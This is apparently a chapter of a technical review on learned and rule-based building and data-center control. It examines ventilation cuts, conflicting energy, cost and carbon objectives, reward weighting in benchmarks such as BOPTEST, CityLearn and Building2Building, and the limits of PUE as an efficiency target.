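Amazon has run the largest deployment with control over outdoor air. *Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes learned economizer settings for more than 10,000 rooftop units at over 200 sites. The reward counts only the energy needed to cool the air. On a month of held-out data from one unit, the learned settings used 5 percent less power than ASHRAE's standard ones. Building operators reviewed the recommended settings and entered them by hand. The company withheld the live results, and the paper reports no CO2 measurements.

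### The ventilation cuts of the 1970s

People tried to save energy by cutting ventilation long before learned control. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1991 fact sheet on sick building syndrome, standards for much of the twentieth century called for about 15 cubic feet per minute (7.1 L/s) of outdoor air per person, mainly to remove body odor. After the 1973 oil embargo, national energy-saving measures reduced this to 5 cubic feet per minute (2.4 L/s). By the balance above, CO2 would then settle about 2,100 ppm above the outdoor level instead of 700 ppm.

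According to the agency, the lower rates were in many cases too low for occupants' health and comfort. ASHRAE's 1981 standard still allowed 5 cubic feet per minute in offices where nobody smoked. In 1989 ASHRAE raised the general minimum back to 15 and the minimum for offices to 20 (9.4 L/s).

The ventilation cuts were only partly to blame. Buildings of that period also had tighter walls, sealed windows and new synthetic materials, so more pollutants entered the air while less fresh air arrived to dilute them. But later research supports reversing the cuts. Olli Seppänen, William Fisk and Mark Mendell reviewed the evidence in 1999 and found that almost all studies, most of them observational, linked ventilation rates below 10 L/s per person to worse health or worse perceived air quality.

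The energy savings appeared on the next utility bill, but correcting the ventilation rate took about 16 years. The correction happened partly because the rate was set in a public standard, where people could dispute it, whereas a learned controller's choice of airflow may be recorded only in the damper log.

### When a damper minimum is enough

Many learned controllers can't reduce fresh air enough to matter, either because they don't control the dampers or because the building sets a minimum damper position, but that minimum can be too low for a crowded space. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested commands only the chiller plant and leaves the fresh-air dampers alone. In Amazon's rooftop units, the damper always stays at least 10 percent open. The training model assumes a supply flow of 8,000 cubic feet per minute, so if the damper lets in 10 percent of that, the unit delivers about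 380 L/s of fresh air. That is enough to keep CO2 below 1,000 ppm for about 44 people. With 80 people, CO2 would settle near 1,480 ppm.

A minimum damper opening is a weaker safeguard when the controller also sets the fan speed. Suppose an engineer sets the minimum at 17 percent because the fan normally delivers 1,000 L/s and the office needs 170 L/s of fresh air. If the controller slows the fan to 400 L/s, the same damper position lets in only 68 L/s, and CO2 rises to about 1,890 ppm with 20 people in the office. In the six-person office, Guo and colleagues allowed the learner to go as low as a 20 percent damper opening and a 10 percent fan speed in the daytime, whereas the old rules used 45 and 30 percent in busy hours. If airflow is proportional to both, the learner could have cut fresh air to about a seventh of its former level without breaking an action constraint, but the CO2 penalty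 prevented this.

Buildings with ordinary rule-based control can have the same flaw, along with stuck dampers and meeting rooms that hold more people than the designer expected. But rules seldom keep a building at its minimum outdoor airflow all day, whereas a learned controller may do so whenever outdoor air is expensive to heat or cool. A minimum that was too low but rarely mattered under the rules then determines how much outdoor air people get. Engineers can guard against this by setting the minimum in liters per second, measuring the flow in the outdoor-air duct and putting a CO2 sensor in the most crowded room.

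## Energy use, electricity cost and carbon emissions as rival objectives

Most of the rewards described so far weigh comfort or air quality against "energy". Designers use that word for three different quantities: the electricity a plant uses, what its owner pays for it, and the carbon dioxide that power stations emit to supply it. If $P_t$ is the plant's power in kilowatts during time step $t$, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step in hours, the three are

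$$E = \sum_t P_t\,\Delta t, \qquad K = \sum_t p_t P_t\,\Delta t + d\,\max_t P_t, \qquad G = \sum_t g_t P_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $p_t$ is the tariff, the price per kilowatt-hour in that step, and $g_t$ is the grid's carbon intensity in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The last term of $K$ is a demand charge, which many commercial customers pay on the highest power they draw in a billing month, at a rate of $d$ per kilowatt.

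Energy use, electricity cost and carbon emissions would be proportional if the price and carbon intensity of electricity were constant and there were no demand charge, so a controller that minimized one would minimize all three. The objectives diverge when prices and carbon intensity vary over the day and the building can store heat.

A demand charge is hard for a reinforcement learner to handle because an extra kilowatt raises the charge only if it sets a new peak for the month. The learner therefore needs the month's highest demand so far as an input and a horizon long enough to include the bill.

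### One evening's heat, served three ways

Suppose a house needs heat at 18:00. The heat pump can supply it then or warm the house in advance, which takes more electricity because some of the heat leaks out.

| When the heat pump runs | Electricity (kWh) | Price per kWh | Cost | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | **10** | \$0.30 | \$3.00 | 400 | 4,000 |
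| 02:00 | 12 | \$0.10 | **\$1.20** | 500 | 6,000 |
| 13:00 | 11 | \$0.20 | \$2.20 | 150 | **1,650** |

A controller that minimizes energy use heats the house at 18:00, one that minimizes electricity cost heats it at 02:00, and one that minimizes carbon emissions heats it at 13:00. Heating at 02:00 is cheapest but emits 50 percent more carbon than heating on demand.

A designer can combine cost and carbon by putting a price on emissions. Heating at 13:00 costs \$1.00 more than heating at 02:00 but avoids 4.35 kg of carbon dioxide, so it is the better choice once the carbon price exceeds about \$230 per metric ton. Heating at 02:00 instead of 18:00 saves \$1.80 an evening, or \$54 over 30 evenings, but a demand charge of \$10 per kilowatt would cancel that saving if preheating raised the month's peak by 5.4 kW.

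### Average and marginal carbon intensity

The values in the carbon column depend on whether they use average or marginal carbon intensity. Average intensity is the total emissions of a region's power stations divided by the electricity they produce. Marginal intensity is the emissions from producing one more kilowatt-hour, which depend on which power station raises its output to supply it.

Suppose the intensities in the table are averages. Solar power makes the 13:00 figure low, but the grid is already using all the solar power available. A gas plant that emits 400 g/kWh meets any extra demand at all three times. Heating then causes 4,000 g of emissions at 18:00, 4,800 g at 02:00 and 4,400 g at 13:00. Heating at 18:00 is now best under the carbon objective, because preheating only burns more gas. If the grid were instead discarding surplus solar power at 13:00, the marginal intensity would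 be close to zero, and preheating at that time would cause even lower emissions than those calculated from the average intensity.

Jiang, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?*, give an example with three generators and consumers who respond to average carbon intensity. In one case, the cheapest generator was the dirtiest and the average was 913 g/kWh. Consumers cut demand by 33 percent, but emissions fell by only 21 percent because the cleaner, more expensive generators cut back. In the other case, the cheapest generator was the cleanest and the average was 400 g/kWh. Consumers cut demand by less than 3 percent, although each kilowatt-hour saved avoided about twice as much carbon dioxide as in the first case.

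Average and marginal carbon intensity also differ widely on a real grid. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, modeled the fossil-fuel generators of PJM, the largest US grid operator, for every hour of 2025. Average intensity was about 350 g/kWh in January and 360 in July, but an extra 100 MW of load added emissions at 650 and 690 g/kWh. Nuclear, hydro and renewable plants lower the average but don't increase their output to meet the extra load.

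Companies that report emissions by location use the regional grid's average emission rate. A data center's added load raises that average, so other consumers report part of the emissions it causes. Shi and Yan estimate that part at 47 to 59 percent, depending on the month. Their model probably overstates it, because it ignores transmission limits and has coal plants meeting extra demand in 45 to 49 percent of hours, compared with 21 to 28 percent of the time in PJM's own data for a site in Virginia. Combining PJM's January shares with typical emission rates for each fuel gives roughly 500 g/kWh for extra demand, which is still well above the average.

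Marginal intensity can also mislead, because it describes a very small change in load, and a large change can use up the marginal generator's capacity. In one January hour, the marginal plant burned coal and emitted 960 g/kWh. It could supply only 47.5 MW of a 100 MW increase, and a gas plant at 400 g/kWh supplied the rest, so the average for the whole increase was 660 g/kWh. For increases of 1 GW, the marginal rate was wrong by more than 10 percent in at least 60 percent of hours in every month except July. The error matters for a large data-center campus or for thousands of buildings that run the same controller, but not for a single house.

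No one can measure marginal intensity directly. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, point out that providers estimate it with models outsiders can't verify, and that one major provider, Electricity Maps, has stopped publishing it. They would rather have grids publish how much surplus power is available. Marginal intensity is also hard to plan around. In PJM's published data, the type of plant at the margin changed from one five-minute interval to the next more than half the time.

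Marginal carbon intensity is still the relevant quantity for a controller that decides when to use electricity, since following average intensity can raise emissions. But a learner trained on a poor estimate of marginal intensity will exploit the estimate's errors. Shifting load only into hours with reported surplus power would be safer, though it would leave fewer opportunities to shift load.

### The 3C reward

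Rewards usually combine these objectives as a weighted sum, though some include only one of them. The building reward in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, multiplies energy use by carbon intensity, adds a temperature term and has no term for cost. Google's building simulator sbsim has a "3C" reward, for comfort, cost and carbon. With the default weights that Li and Zhang describe, it is

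$$r = 0.2\,C_1 - 0.4\,C_2 - 0.4\,C_3$$

The comfort term $C_1$ is zero when every occupied zone is within its temperature band and negative otherwise. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, define the cost term as the current cost divided by the cost of running everything at full power:

$$C_2 = \frac{p_t W_t + q_t Q_t}{p_t W_{\max} + q_t Q_{\max}}$$

$W_t$ is electric power, $Q_t$ is the power from burning gas, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are their prices. The carbon term $C_3$ has the same form, with emission rates in place of prices.

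In a building without gas, the electricity price appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this formula and cancels out, leaving $C_2 = W_t/W_{\max}$. The emission rate cancels in the same way, so $C_3$ is identical to $C_2$. The reward then counts energy use twice, with a total weight of 0.8, and gives the learner no incentive to move load to cheaper or cleaner hours.

Including gas restores only part of the incentive. Suppose the electric and gas equipment can each draw 100 kW and gas costs \$0.05 per kWh. If the electricity price triples from \$0.10 to \$0.30 per kWh, the penalty for using the same amount of electricity rises by only 29 percent. This is an inference from the published formula. Dividing by a constant, rather than by a value that rises with the electricity price, would fix the problem.

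Cost and carbon also moved together in Li and Zhang's simulated office. The standard learner reduced cost by 9.9 percent and carbon by 10.5 percent compared with the building's usual schedule. Under every policy they report, the building's energy cost was between \$1.80 and \$1.84 per kilogram of carbon dioxide. Two terms this closely proportional give the learner hardly more information than one.

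The simulated day was a poor test of the weights. Electricity accounted for \$35.44 of the \$35.51 minimum daily cost, and most of it went to fans and pumps that the controller couldn't switch off. Lowering the comfort weight to 0.05 and raising the cost weight to 0.55 changed the daily cost by less than 1 percent. The exception was a learner with a comfort weight of 0.4 and a longer horizon, which preheated the building and raised the cost to \$38.49.

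*When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in four simulated plants, where the controller could typically influence only a tenth to a thousandth of the hourly cost. To address this, the paper subtracts the cost of a reference controller running under the same weather and load. The subtraction doesn't change which policy is best, but one of the learners couldn't learn without it.

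Double counting can also lead a designer to underestimate how strongly the reward favors saving energy. Goldfeder and colleagues warn that a combined weight of 0.6 or more on cost and carbon may lead the learner to lower the hot-water temperature too far. The zones then need more air to stay warm, and the fans later use much more electricity. The default weights on cost and carbon add up to 0.8. This problem didn't occur on Li and Zhang's mild July day, when the building needed almost no heating.

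### One controller under several objectives

The clearest way to measure how much these objectives conflict would be to train the same controller separately on energy, cost and carbon, then score each version on all three. Zaregarizi and Yavari did part of this with their five simulated homes. One learner's reward contained only electricity use, while another used their setpoint-band reward, which adds comfort and a price or carbon term.

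| Measure (rule-based controller = 1) | Energy-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 1.204 | 1.032 |
| Electricity cost | 1.350 | 1.112 |
| Carbon emissions | 1.262 | 1.092 |
| Daily peak | 1.455 | 0.963 |

The learner rewarded only for saving energy did worse than the other learner on everything else, but it also used more electricity, so it failed at its own objective. A well-trained energy-only learner could always do at least as well on energy by copying the other learner's commands. The table therefore mainly shows that training was incomplete, and it provides little evidence of how much cost or carbon a successful energy-saving controller would give up.

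In *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated a two-story house in Indiana for one winter, using the same cost-minimizing MPC to control only the lower floor under two tariffs. Under a flat tariff, the controller mostly kept the lower floor at the bottom of its comfort band. Under a time-of-use tariff (\$0.086 per kWh at night to \$0.211 at peak hours), it warmed the lower floor to the top of the band before each expensive period and then let it cool.

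With a heat pump, the house saved \$29 over the winter under the flat tariff and \$62 under the time-of-use tariff. By the paper's formulas, about two thirds of the \$62 came from load shifting and the rest from lower temperatures. The lower floor appeared to save \$103, but the upper floor's heating bill rose by \$41, which upstairs neighbors would pay if the floors were separate apartments. The results are all in dollars, so they don't show whether emissions rose or fell.

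Reducing peak demand can also conflict with saving energy. In simulations for *Optimal Coordination of Heat Pump Demand Flexibility and Battery Energy Storage* (2026), a controller that protected the local grid preheated with inefficient resistance heaters when this would lower the peak, and it reduced heating energy by 16.3 percent. A version that never preheated with those heaters reduced it by 21.3 percent.

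### New peaks when everyone follows one price

A price that moves one building's load to an hour of low demand can create a new peak if every building responds to it. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rural German network with 99 connections and one transformer. In the main winter case, 30 percent of the connections had an electric car, 30 percent a heat pump and 30 percent solar panels. When each device minimized its own cost, they all ran at full power in the same cheap quarter-hours, and the load on the transformer reached 253 percent of its rated capacity. When the cars instead started charging at random times and the heat pumps followed demand, the load reached 78.5 percent.

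Adding heat pumps to another 30 percent of connections raised the peak by about 110 percentage points with price optimization but only about 10 without it. The simulated heat pumps were unusually powerful, which favors synchronized peaks, but varying their characteristics lowered the peak by only 1 to 3 percent. A time-varying grid fee mostly moved the peak to the hours when the fee was lowest. A central controller that minimized the peak kept the transformer's peak load at 37.9 percent.

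These results assume that prices stay the same however many devices respond to them. Lion Hirth argues that this greatly exaggerates the problem. When a national fleet of devices moves to the cheapest hour, the added demand raises that hour's wholesale price and makes other hours more attractive. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated a German neighborhood where half the households had price-optimized electric cars. The local peak rose by 260 percent with fixed prices, after adjusting for higher electricity consumption, but by 5 percent when prices responded to demand. For home batteries, Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, found that the peak rose by 83 percent with fixed prices and fell by 6 percent with responsive ones.

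The argument is convincing for hourly wholesale prices and devices spread evenly across a country. It also assumes that electricity retailers anticipate how their customers will respond, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they currently don't. If the devices are concentrated in one neighborhood, the national price barely reacts to them and the local peak returns. Time-of-use tariffs don't react to demand either, because suppliers set them in advance. In Hirth's simulations in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026), such a tariff produced the same peak as fixed wholesale prices. Hirth expects heating and cooling to behave like batteries and cars but hasn't simulated them.

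Field evidence supports the concern about time-of-use tariffs, although it comes from cars and batteries. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, randomly assigned 202 electric cars in Alberta to a time-of-use discount, centrally managed charging or no change. They used the measured charging to calculate the load on hypothetical transformers serving ten cars each. The discount moved charging out of the evening but more than doubled the number of overloads compared with the earlier peak periods. Managed charging reduced evening overloads without creating new ones at night. However, 20 of 70 drivers left the managed group, partly because of software problems, compared with 9 of 70 in the discount group. Hirth also cites a British trial with 708 home-battery installations, in which grid imports peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 percent above the old evening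 peak.

The building that follows the price keeps the savings, while the network operator has to buy the larger transformer and usually recovers the expense through charges on all its customers, including those with no load to shift. A demand charge doesn't solve this, because it depends on each building's own peak. Ten buildings that each draw 8 kW pay the same demand charges whether they draw it at ten different times or all at 02:00, but the transformer has to carry 80 kW only in the second case.

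## Scorecards in standard building-control tests

Most of the studies so far used their own building, weather, prices and baseline, so their savings aren't directly comparable. Standard tests remove some of these differences. Every controller runs the same simulated building under the same weather, and the test software scores each controller on a fixed list of indicators.

The indicators are separate from the reward, which each designer still writes. A designer can double every term in a reward, or add terms that only help training, so two designers' total rewards aren't comparable. The total also excludes any outcome the reward omits. Under Liebeskind and colleagues' lowest comfort weight, leaving the simulated Brussels house unheated earned the best reward, and only a separate count of kelvin-hours shows how cold the house was.

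*CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) also records what the controller requested and what the equipment did. In the paper's example, a car charger requests 7.2 kW from a connection with 3 kW to spare. The simulator supplies 3 kW and logs the other 4.2 kW as rejected. Without that log, a controller that constantly requested more power than was available would appear to respect the limit as well as one that stayed within it.

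### BOPTEST's indicators

BOPTEST, from the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), is a collection of about a dozen buildings, including the Brussels house. IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation* defines the indicators reported for every test.

| Indicator | Unit | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal discomfort | K h per zone | Degrees outside the comfort range, summed over time and averaged over zones |
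| Air-quality discomfort | ppm h per zone | Carbon dioxide above a threshold, summed and averaged in the same way |
| Energy | kWh/m² | All energy the HVAC system uses |
| Cost | \$/m² | Energy times a constant, day-and-night or real-time price |
| Emissions | kg CO2/m² | Energy times the emission factor of its source |
| Peak demand | kW/m² | Highest 15-minute average, separately for electricity, gas and district heating |
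| Computing time | None (a ratio) | Time the controller needs to compute a command, divided by the length of the control step |

The documentation gives the air-quality unit as ppm h/m², but its formula divides by the number of zones, not floor area. The cost formula leaves out demand charges, so a user who pays one must calculate it from peak demand.

Several of these indicators are averages that can hide a failure. A mean over fifteen zones can obscure one cold room, as it did in the Madrid controller's reward. The computing-time ratio is a mean over all steps. If a controller uses a tenth of the available time in 95 steps and five times the available time in the 96th, its ratio is only 0.15, even though one command arrived too late.

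Under BOPTEST, developers also grade their own controllers on installation effort. One grade covers how much the controller has to disturb the building to collect training data, on a scale that includes experiments for which people may have to leave. This disturbance is a real burden for learned controllers, but the developers' own grades are weak evidence of it. A more objective figure is the most an owner could spend on a controller and recover within five years, which is five times the annual saving over the baseline.

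The core list has no indicator of equipment wear, such as the number of compressor starts or valve movements. A controller could switch a heat pump on and off all day, and its scores would suffer only from any extra energy use that the simulation models. IBPSA's *Additional KPI Specification and Calculation*, a longer list of candidates, includes the fraction of time each machine runs, but the core list does not. Run time also wouldn't reveal cycling, because a machine that runs for twelve hours without a break has the same run time as one that starts 72 times and runs for ten minutes each time.

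IBPSA's developers have been working on this gap. In *New KPI Proposal*, Blum and Zanetti (2024) suggested an indicator called actuator travel, to catch equipment that cycles or oscillates around its target. They first measured it as the length of the curve that a command traces over time. By February 2025, the group had settled on total movement instead, so a valve that moves up by 1 and down by 1 has traveled 2 (IBPSA, *BOPTEST Task 2 Virtual Progress Meeting*, 2025). The indicator averages this over all actuators with equal weights, because good weights are hard to find and manufacturers may not want to share data on how movement wears out their products.

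Weighting all actuators equally could matter a lot. Suppose a plant has one compressor and nine dampers, and the compressor is far more expensive to replace than a damper. Ten extra compressor starts a day add 20 to the total travel, but the average stays the same if each damper opens and closes about one time fewer a day.

By November 2025, IBPSA had added the calculation to BOPTEST's software but still had to mark the actuators in each simulated building. The core list in the documentation doesn't yet include the indicator. Published BOPTEST scores therefore provide no evidence about wear.

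The simulated buildings may also make controllers look better than they are. At the February meeting, one participant reported that MPC did better on a simulated building than on the real one, because the simulation leaves out random events such as people moving the blinds.

### District scores and outages in CityLearn

CityLearn simulates a group of buildings with batteries, solar panels and heat pumps, and it scores their combined load. It can therefore register the shared peaks that appear when every building follows the same price. Besides the highest peak and the average daily peak, it reports the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, and ramping. *MERLIN* (2023), a study that used CityLearn, defines ramping as

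$$R = \sum_h \left|E_h - E_{h-1}\right|$$

where $E_h$ is the district's net electricity use in hour $h$. A district that uses 10, 20, 10 and 20 kWh in four successive hours has a ramping score of 30. One that uses 10, 10, 20 and 20 kWh scores 10, with the same total and the same peak.

CityLearn can also simulate power cuts, during which the buildings have only their own batteries and solar panels. According to *Applications in CityLearn Gym Environment for Multi-Objective Control Benchmarking in Grid-Interactive Buildings* (2024), the chance of a cut on any day is the grid's average number of interruptions per year divided by 365. The software draws the length of each cut from an exponential distribution based on the grid's average cut length. With 1.5 interruptions a year, 22 percent of simulated years would have no cut. A controller that empties its battery every evening would look resilient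 in those years, so a fair test needs many random draws.

CityLearn's hourly steps also limit what it can detect. Fonseca and colleagues took one artificial year of data, recorded every 15 seconds, and averaged it over longer intervals. Annual energy stayed the same, but the highest peak fell from 281.5 kW to 188.2 kW with 15-minute averages and to 96.8 kW with hourly ones. Demand charges commonly use 15-minute intervals, so BOPTEST's choice is suitable for calculating an electricity bill, but neither 15-minute nor hourly averages would reveal a brief overload of a cable or fuse.

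### One weight for thousands of buildings

BOPTEST and CityLearn leave the reward to the user. Sinergym, which turns about 30 detailed building models into training environments, is closer to a gymnasium for learners than to a fixed examination. *Building2Building*, released in July 2026, instead defines one reward for all its environments:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{Z\,\tau_T}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\left(T_z - T_z^{*}\right)^2 - \frac{w_E}{\tau_E}\,E_t$$

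$Z$ is the number of zones, $T_z$ and $T_z^*$ are a zone's actual and target temperatures, and $E_t$ is the HVAC energy per square meter in the latest step. The constant $\tau_E$ is the average energy per step that a rule-based baseline controller uses in the same type of building and climate. The other constant, $\tau_T$, is 1 everywhere, on the grounds that a degree means the same in any building, so only the energy term is scaled.

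The weight $w_E$ is therefore the average amount per step that a controller loses if it uses as much energy as the baseline. At $w_E = 0.5$, switching everything off saves 0.5 per step on average, which equals the penalty for being 0.7 K off target in every zone. At $w_E = 5$, the saving equals the penalty for being 2.2 K off in every zone.

But the same weight still led to different trade-offs in different buildings. *Building2Building* trained learners with weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in two types of office. Temperatures hardly shifted in the medium office, but in the small office, learners with high weights turned the HVAC system off. The benchmark uses 0.5 because no building in its small test set produced such a result at that weight.

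A likely reason is that $\tau_E$ reflects how much energy a building uses, whereas the trade-off depends on how much energy it saves per degree of temperature deviation. Suppose that a one-degree deviation saves 5 percent of baseline energy in one building and 20 percent in another. With a squared temperature penalty, the best deviation is $w_E$ times half that fraction. At $w_E = 5$, it is 0.125 K in the first building and 0.5 K in the second. Scaling by a baseline makes the weights less arbitrary, but the same weight can still produce different trade-offs in different buildings.

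*Building2Building* also divides each controller's total reward by the baseline's. Both totals are negative, so a score below 1 beats the baseline. In eight houses with a constant target and no energy term, learners beat the baseline every time in one season, with a median score of 0.09, and lost every time in the other, with a median of 3.23. Because the reward squares the temperature error, a score of 3.23 corresponds to a typical error 1.8 times the baseline's. That could mean 0.18 K instead of 0.1 K, which nobody would notice, or 1.8 K instead of 1 K, which many people would.

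### Three ways to rank controllers

Once a test has produced several indicators, the simplest way to rank controllers is by a weighted total. It usually divides each indicator $\kappa_i$ by the value for a reference controller $b$, to remove the units:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\kappa_i(\pi)}{\kappa_i(b)}$$

The 2020 CityLearn Challenge gave equal weight to five such ratios. *A Centralised Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2020) lists them as the annual peak, average daily peak, ramping, one minus the load factor, and net electricity use. The first four describe the shape of the load. A controller that used 10 percent more electricity than the reference but lowered each of the other four by 5 percent would score 0.98, which is better than the reference's score of 1.

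A Pareto front requires no weights and consists of the controllers that no other controller dominates. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. The third method is to set thresholds, discard any controller that exceeds them, and rank the rest on a single indicator. Liebeskind and colleagues used all three methods for different parts of their comparison.

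The methods can give different results even with three controllers and two indicators. The figures below are invented. The reference controller is set at 100, and lower values are better.

| Controller | Energy | Discomfort | Total at 80/20 | Total at 75/25 | Total at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 130 | **90.0** | 92.5 | 105.0 |
| B | 92 | 98 | 93.2 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| C | 102 | 60 | 93.6 | **91.5** | **81.0** |

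Moving five points of weight from energy to discomfort changes the top-scoring controller from A to C. All three controllers are on the Pareto front, so Pareto dominance doesn't rank them. If discomfort may not exceed the reference level, A is excluded and B uses the least energy of those left.

B is the only controller that improves on the reference in both energy and discomfort, but no choice of weights ranks it first. Using A on 45 percent of days and C on the rest would average the same energy as B with less discomfort, so either A or C always has a better weighted total than B. Occupants may still prefer B to this mix, which would leave them uncomfortable on nearly half the days. A discomfort limit can select a compromise like B, but the result depends on the exact limit. With a limit of 97, C would win.

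### A cheaper controller with a higher peak

Fonseca and colleagues compared controllers in a one-year simulation of a community of 17 members with electric cars. These controllers follow rules and have no reward, but each rule has an aim that serves the same purpose. The reference controller charges cars as soon as they arrive, and the basic one also responds to prices.

| Controller | Cost (thousand euros) | Grid import (MWh) | Peak (kW) | Departures with the minimum charge |
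|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 28.7 | 166.8 | 104.7 | 100% |
| Basic | 24.4 | 145.4 | 121.4 | 100% |
| Smart | 22.3 | 135.2 | about 105 | 93.8% |
| Community | 22.0 | 133.3 | 104.6 | 93.8% |

The basic controller cut the cost by 15 percent, as intended, but raised peak demand by 16 percent. The cost excludes any demand charge. If peak demand rose by the same amount every month, a charge of about 21 euros per kilowatt per month would cancel the saving.

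The community controller had the lowest cost and kept the peak down, but in about 170 of 2,757 departures, the car left with less than the minimum charge. The controller saved roughly 14 euros for each of those departures compared with the basic controller. Some drivers would accept that, but others would be stranded, and neither the cost nor the peak shows this.

Ratios to the reference controller can also exaggerate differences. The three newer controllers were more than 14 times as likely as the reference to bring a car within five percentage points of its requested charge. The reference scored badly here because it usually filled the battery, which few drivers would mind. An older controller requested 49.5 MWh beyond the electrical limits, 9,800 times as much as the reference. That ratio is so large mainly because the reference requested almost nothing beyond the limits.

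### One score or all of them

The main argument for a single score is that someone eventually has to choose a controller, and to calculate a total they must state how they weigh the indicators. A single score also makes selective reporting harder. Suppose a new controller is no better than the baseline, and each of nine indicators is independently as likely to favor one as the other. The new controller will then beat the baseline on at least one indicator 99.8 percent of the time, and its designers can highlight that result in the abstract. Real indicators are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but designers may still be tempted to report only the favorable results.

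Long lists of indicators are also hard to use. CityLearn v3 exported 5,227 rows of indicators in a test with four communities. Pareto fronts help less as the list grows, because almost every controller is best at something. How to compare controllers on many indicators and scenarios is a common question about BOPTEST, according to IBPSA's February minutes.

Scorecards should report every indicator because whoever sets the weights in a total is judging what matters to other people. The manager of a building with a high demand charge and the manager of one with frail residents should rank the same controllers differently, and they need the separate figures to do so. A total can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with the controller's skill. In the simulated California office, constant minimum setpoints beat Li and Zhang's standard learner, so a good score there is weak evidence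 of skill unless the scorecard includes a trivial baseline like this one.

A reasonable compromise is to set thresholds for essential services before the test, rank the controllers that meet them on a total with weights announced in advance, and publish every indicator in its physical units. The thresholds can still be too strict. If every car had to leave with its minimum charge and the peak could not exceed the reference's, the community's cheaper controllers would all fail, and the reference would rank first without having improved anything.

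## Power usage effectiveness as a target and what it leaves out

Data-center operators have long had a standard score of their own. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced power usage effectiveness (PUE) in 2007. It is the energy that enters the whole facility divided by the energy that reaches the computing (IT) equipment:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{E_{DC}}{E_{IT}} = 1 + \frac{E_{overhead}}{E_{IT}}$$

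Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy used for computing. ISO/IEC (2016) adopted this formula in standard 30134-2 and specified that both quantities must cover the same period. Servers, storage and network equipment count as computing, and so do the small fans inside each server. Everything else is overhead, mainly cooling and the losses in power equipment. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

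Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, put the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) at 1.52, down from 2.50 in 2007 and 1.65 in 2014. That average counts every facility equally, regardless of size. Weighting facilities by size gives 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

### Warmer air and server fans

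Suppose the servers in a data center draw 1,000 kW, including 50 kW for their fans, and the overhead is 200 kW. If the operator lets the supply air get warmer, the cooling plant has less to do and the overhead falls to 170 kW. But the server fans speed up to protect the chips, and their power doubles. That takes only about 26 percent more speed, because fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed.

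The last column of the table shows a different change, in which liquid cooling replaces the server fans and adds 20 kW of pump power to the overhead.

| Power in kW | Original | Warmer air | Liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers without fans | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Server fans | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Overhead | 200 | 170 | 220 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,220 | 1,170 |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Total divided by servers without fans | 1.26 | 1.28 | 1.23 |

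PUE ranks the three versions in reverse order of efficiency. With warmer air, the facility uses 20 kW more for the same computing, but its PUE improves because the extra server fan power makes the denominator larger. Even if the warmer air had saved no cooling energy, PUE would have fallen to 1.19. Dividing the facility's power by the servers' power without fans gives the right order, but few operators meter server fans separately.

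This shifts power use elsewhere in the facility. A reward that counts only the cooling plant's energy would also miss that increase and record a saving of 30 kW, whereas a reward based on the facility's total power would account for the shift. Dividing by computing energy helps people compare months with different loads, but a controller choosing between two commands doesn't need the division because the computing work is the same either way.

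The figures are invented, but the effect follows from the definition of PUE. Its size in a real facility depends on the servers. Many keep their fans at a steady speed until the air exceeds a certain temperature, and below that temperature warmer air saves energy overall.

### Google's models of 2014 and 2016

*Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014) describes a neural network that predicts PUE at Google's data centers from 19 inputs, including the computing load, the weather, the number of chillers and towers running, and several setpoints. The data covered about two years at five-minute intervals. The average error on test data was 0.004, which Gao describes as 0.4 percent of a PUE of 1.1. That is 4 percent of the overhead of 0.1, the only part a cooling controller is meant to reduce. Gao shuffled the records before splitting them into training and test sets,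 so most test records were within five or ten minutes of a training record. This probably made the error look smaller than it would be on a new month of data.

Engineers used the network's predictions to evaluate changes before making them, but the network did not control anything. In one case, it predicted that raising two water-temperature setpoints by 3°F would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google then ran a site with the higher setpoints for three weeks and compared the results with a year and a half of earlier data at similar server load and outdoor humidity. PUE fell by the predicted amount when the cooling towers ran without chillers, but not when the chillers were on.

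For a 1,000 kW load, a PUE reduction of 0.005 amounts to 5 kW, so about 5 kW of extra server-fan power would cancel it. Comparing periods with the same server load wouldn't reveal this, because the meter counts fan power as part of that load. The fans may well not have responded to such a small change, but Gao gives no figures for them. Gao does acknowledge that PUE is a ratio and doesn't indicate a facility's total energy use.

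Two years later, PUE became the objective of a system that recommended actions to operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a group of neural networks trained to predict average future PUE. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could check its recommendations against operating limits. Those limits would also have restricted how far the system could warm the air.

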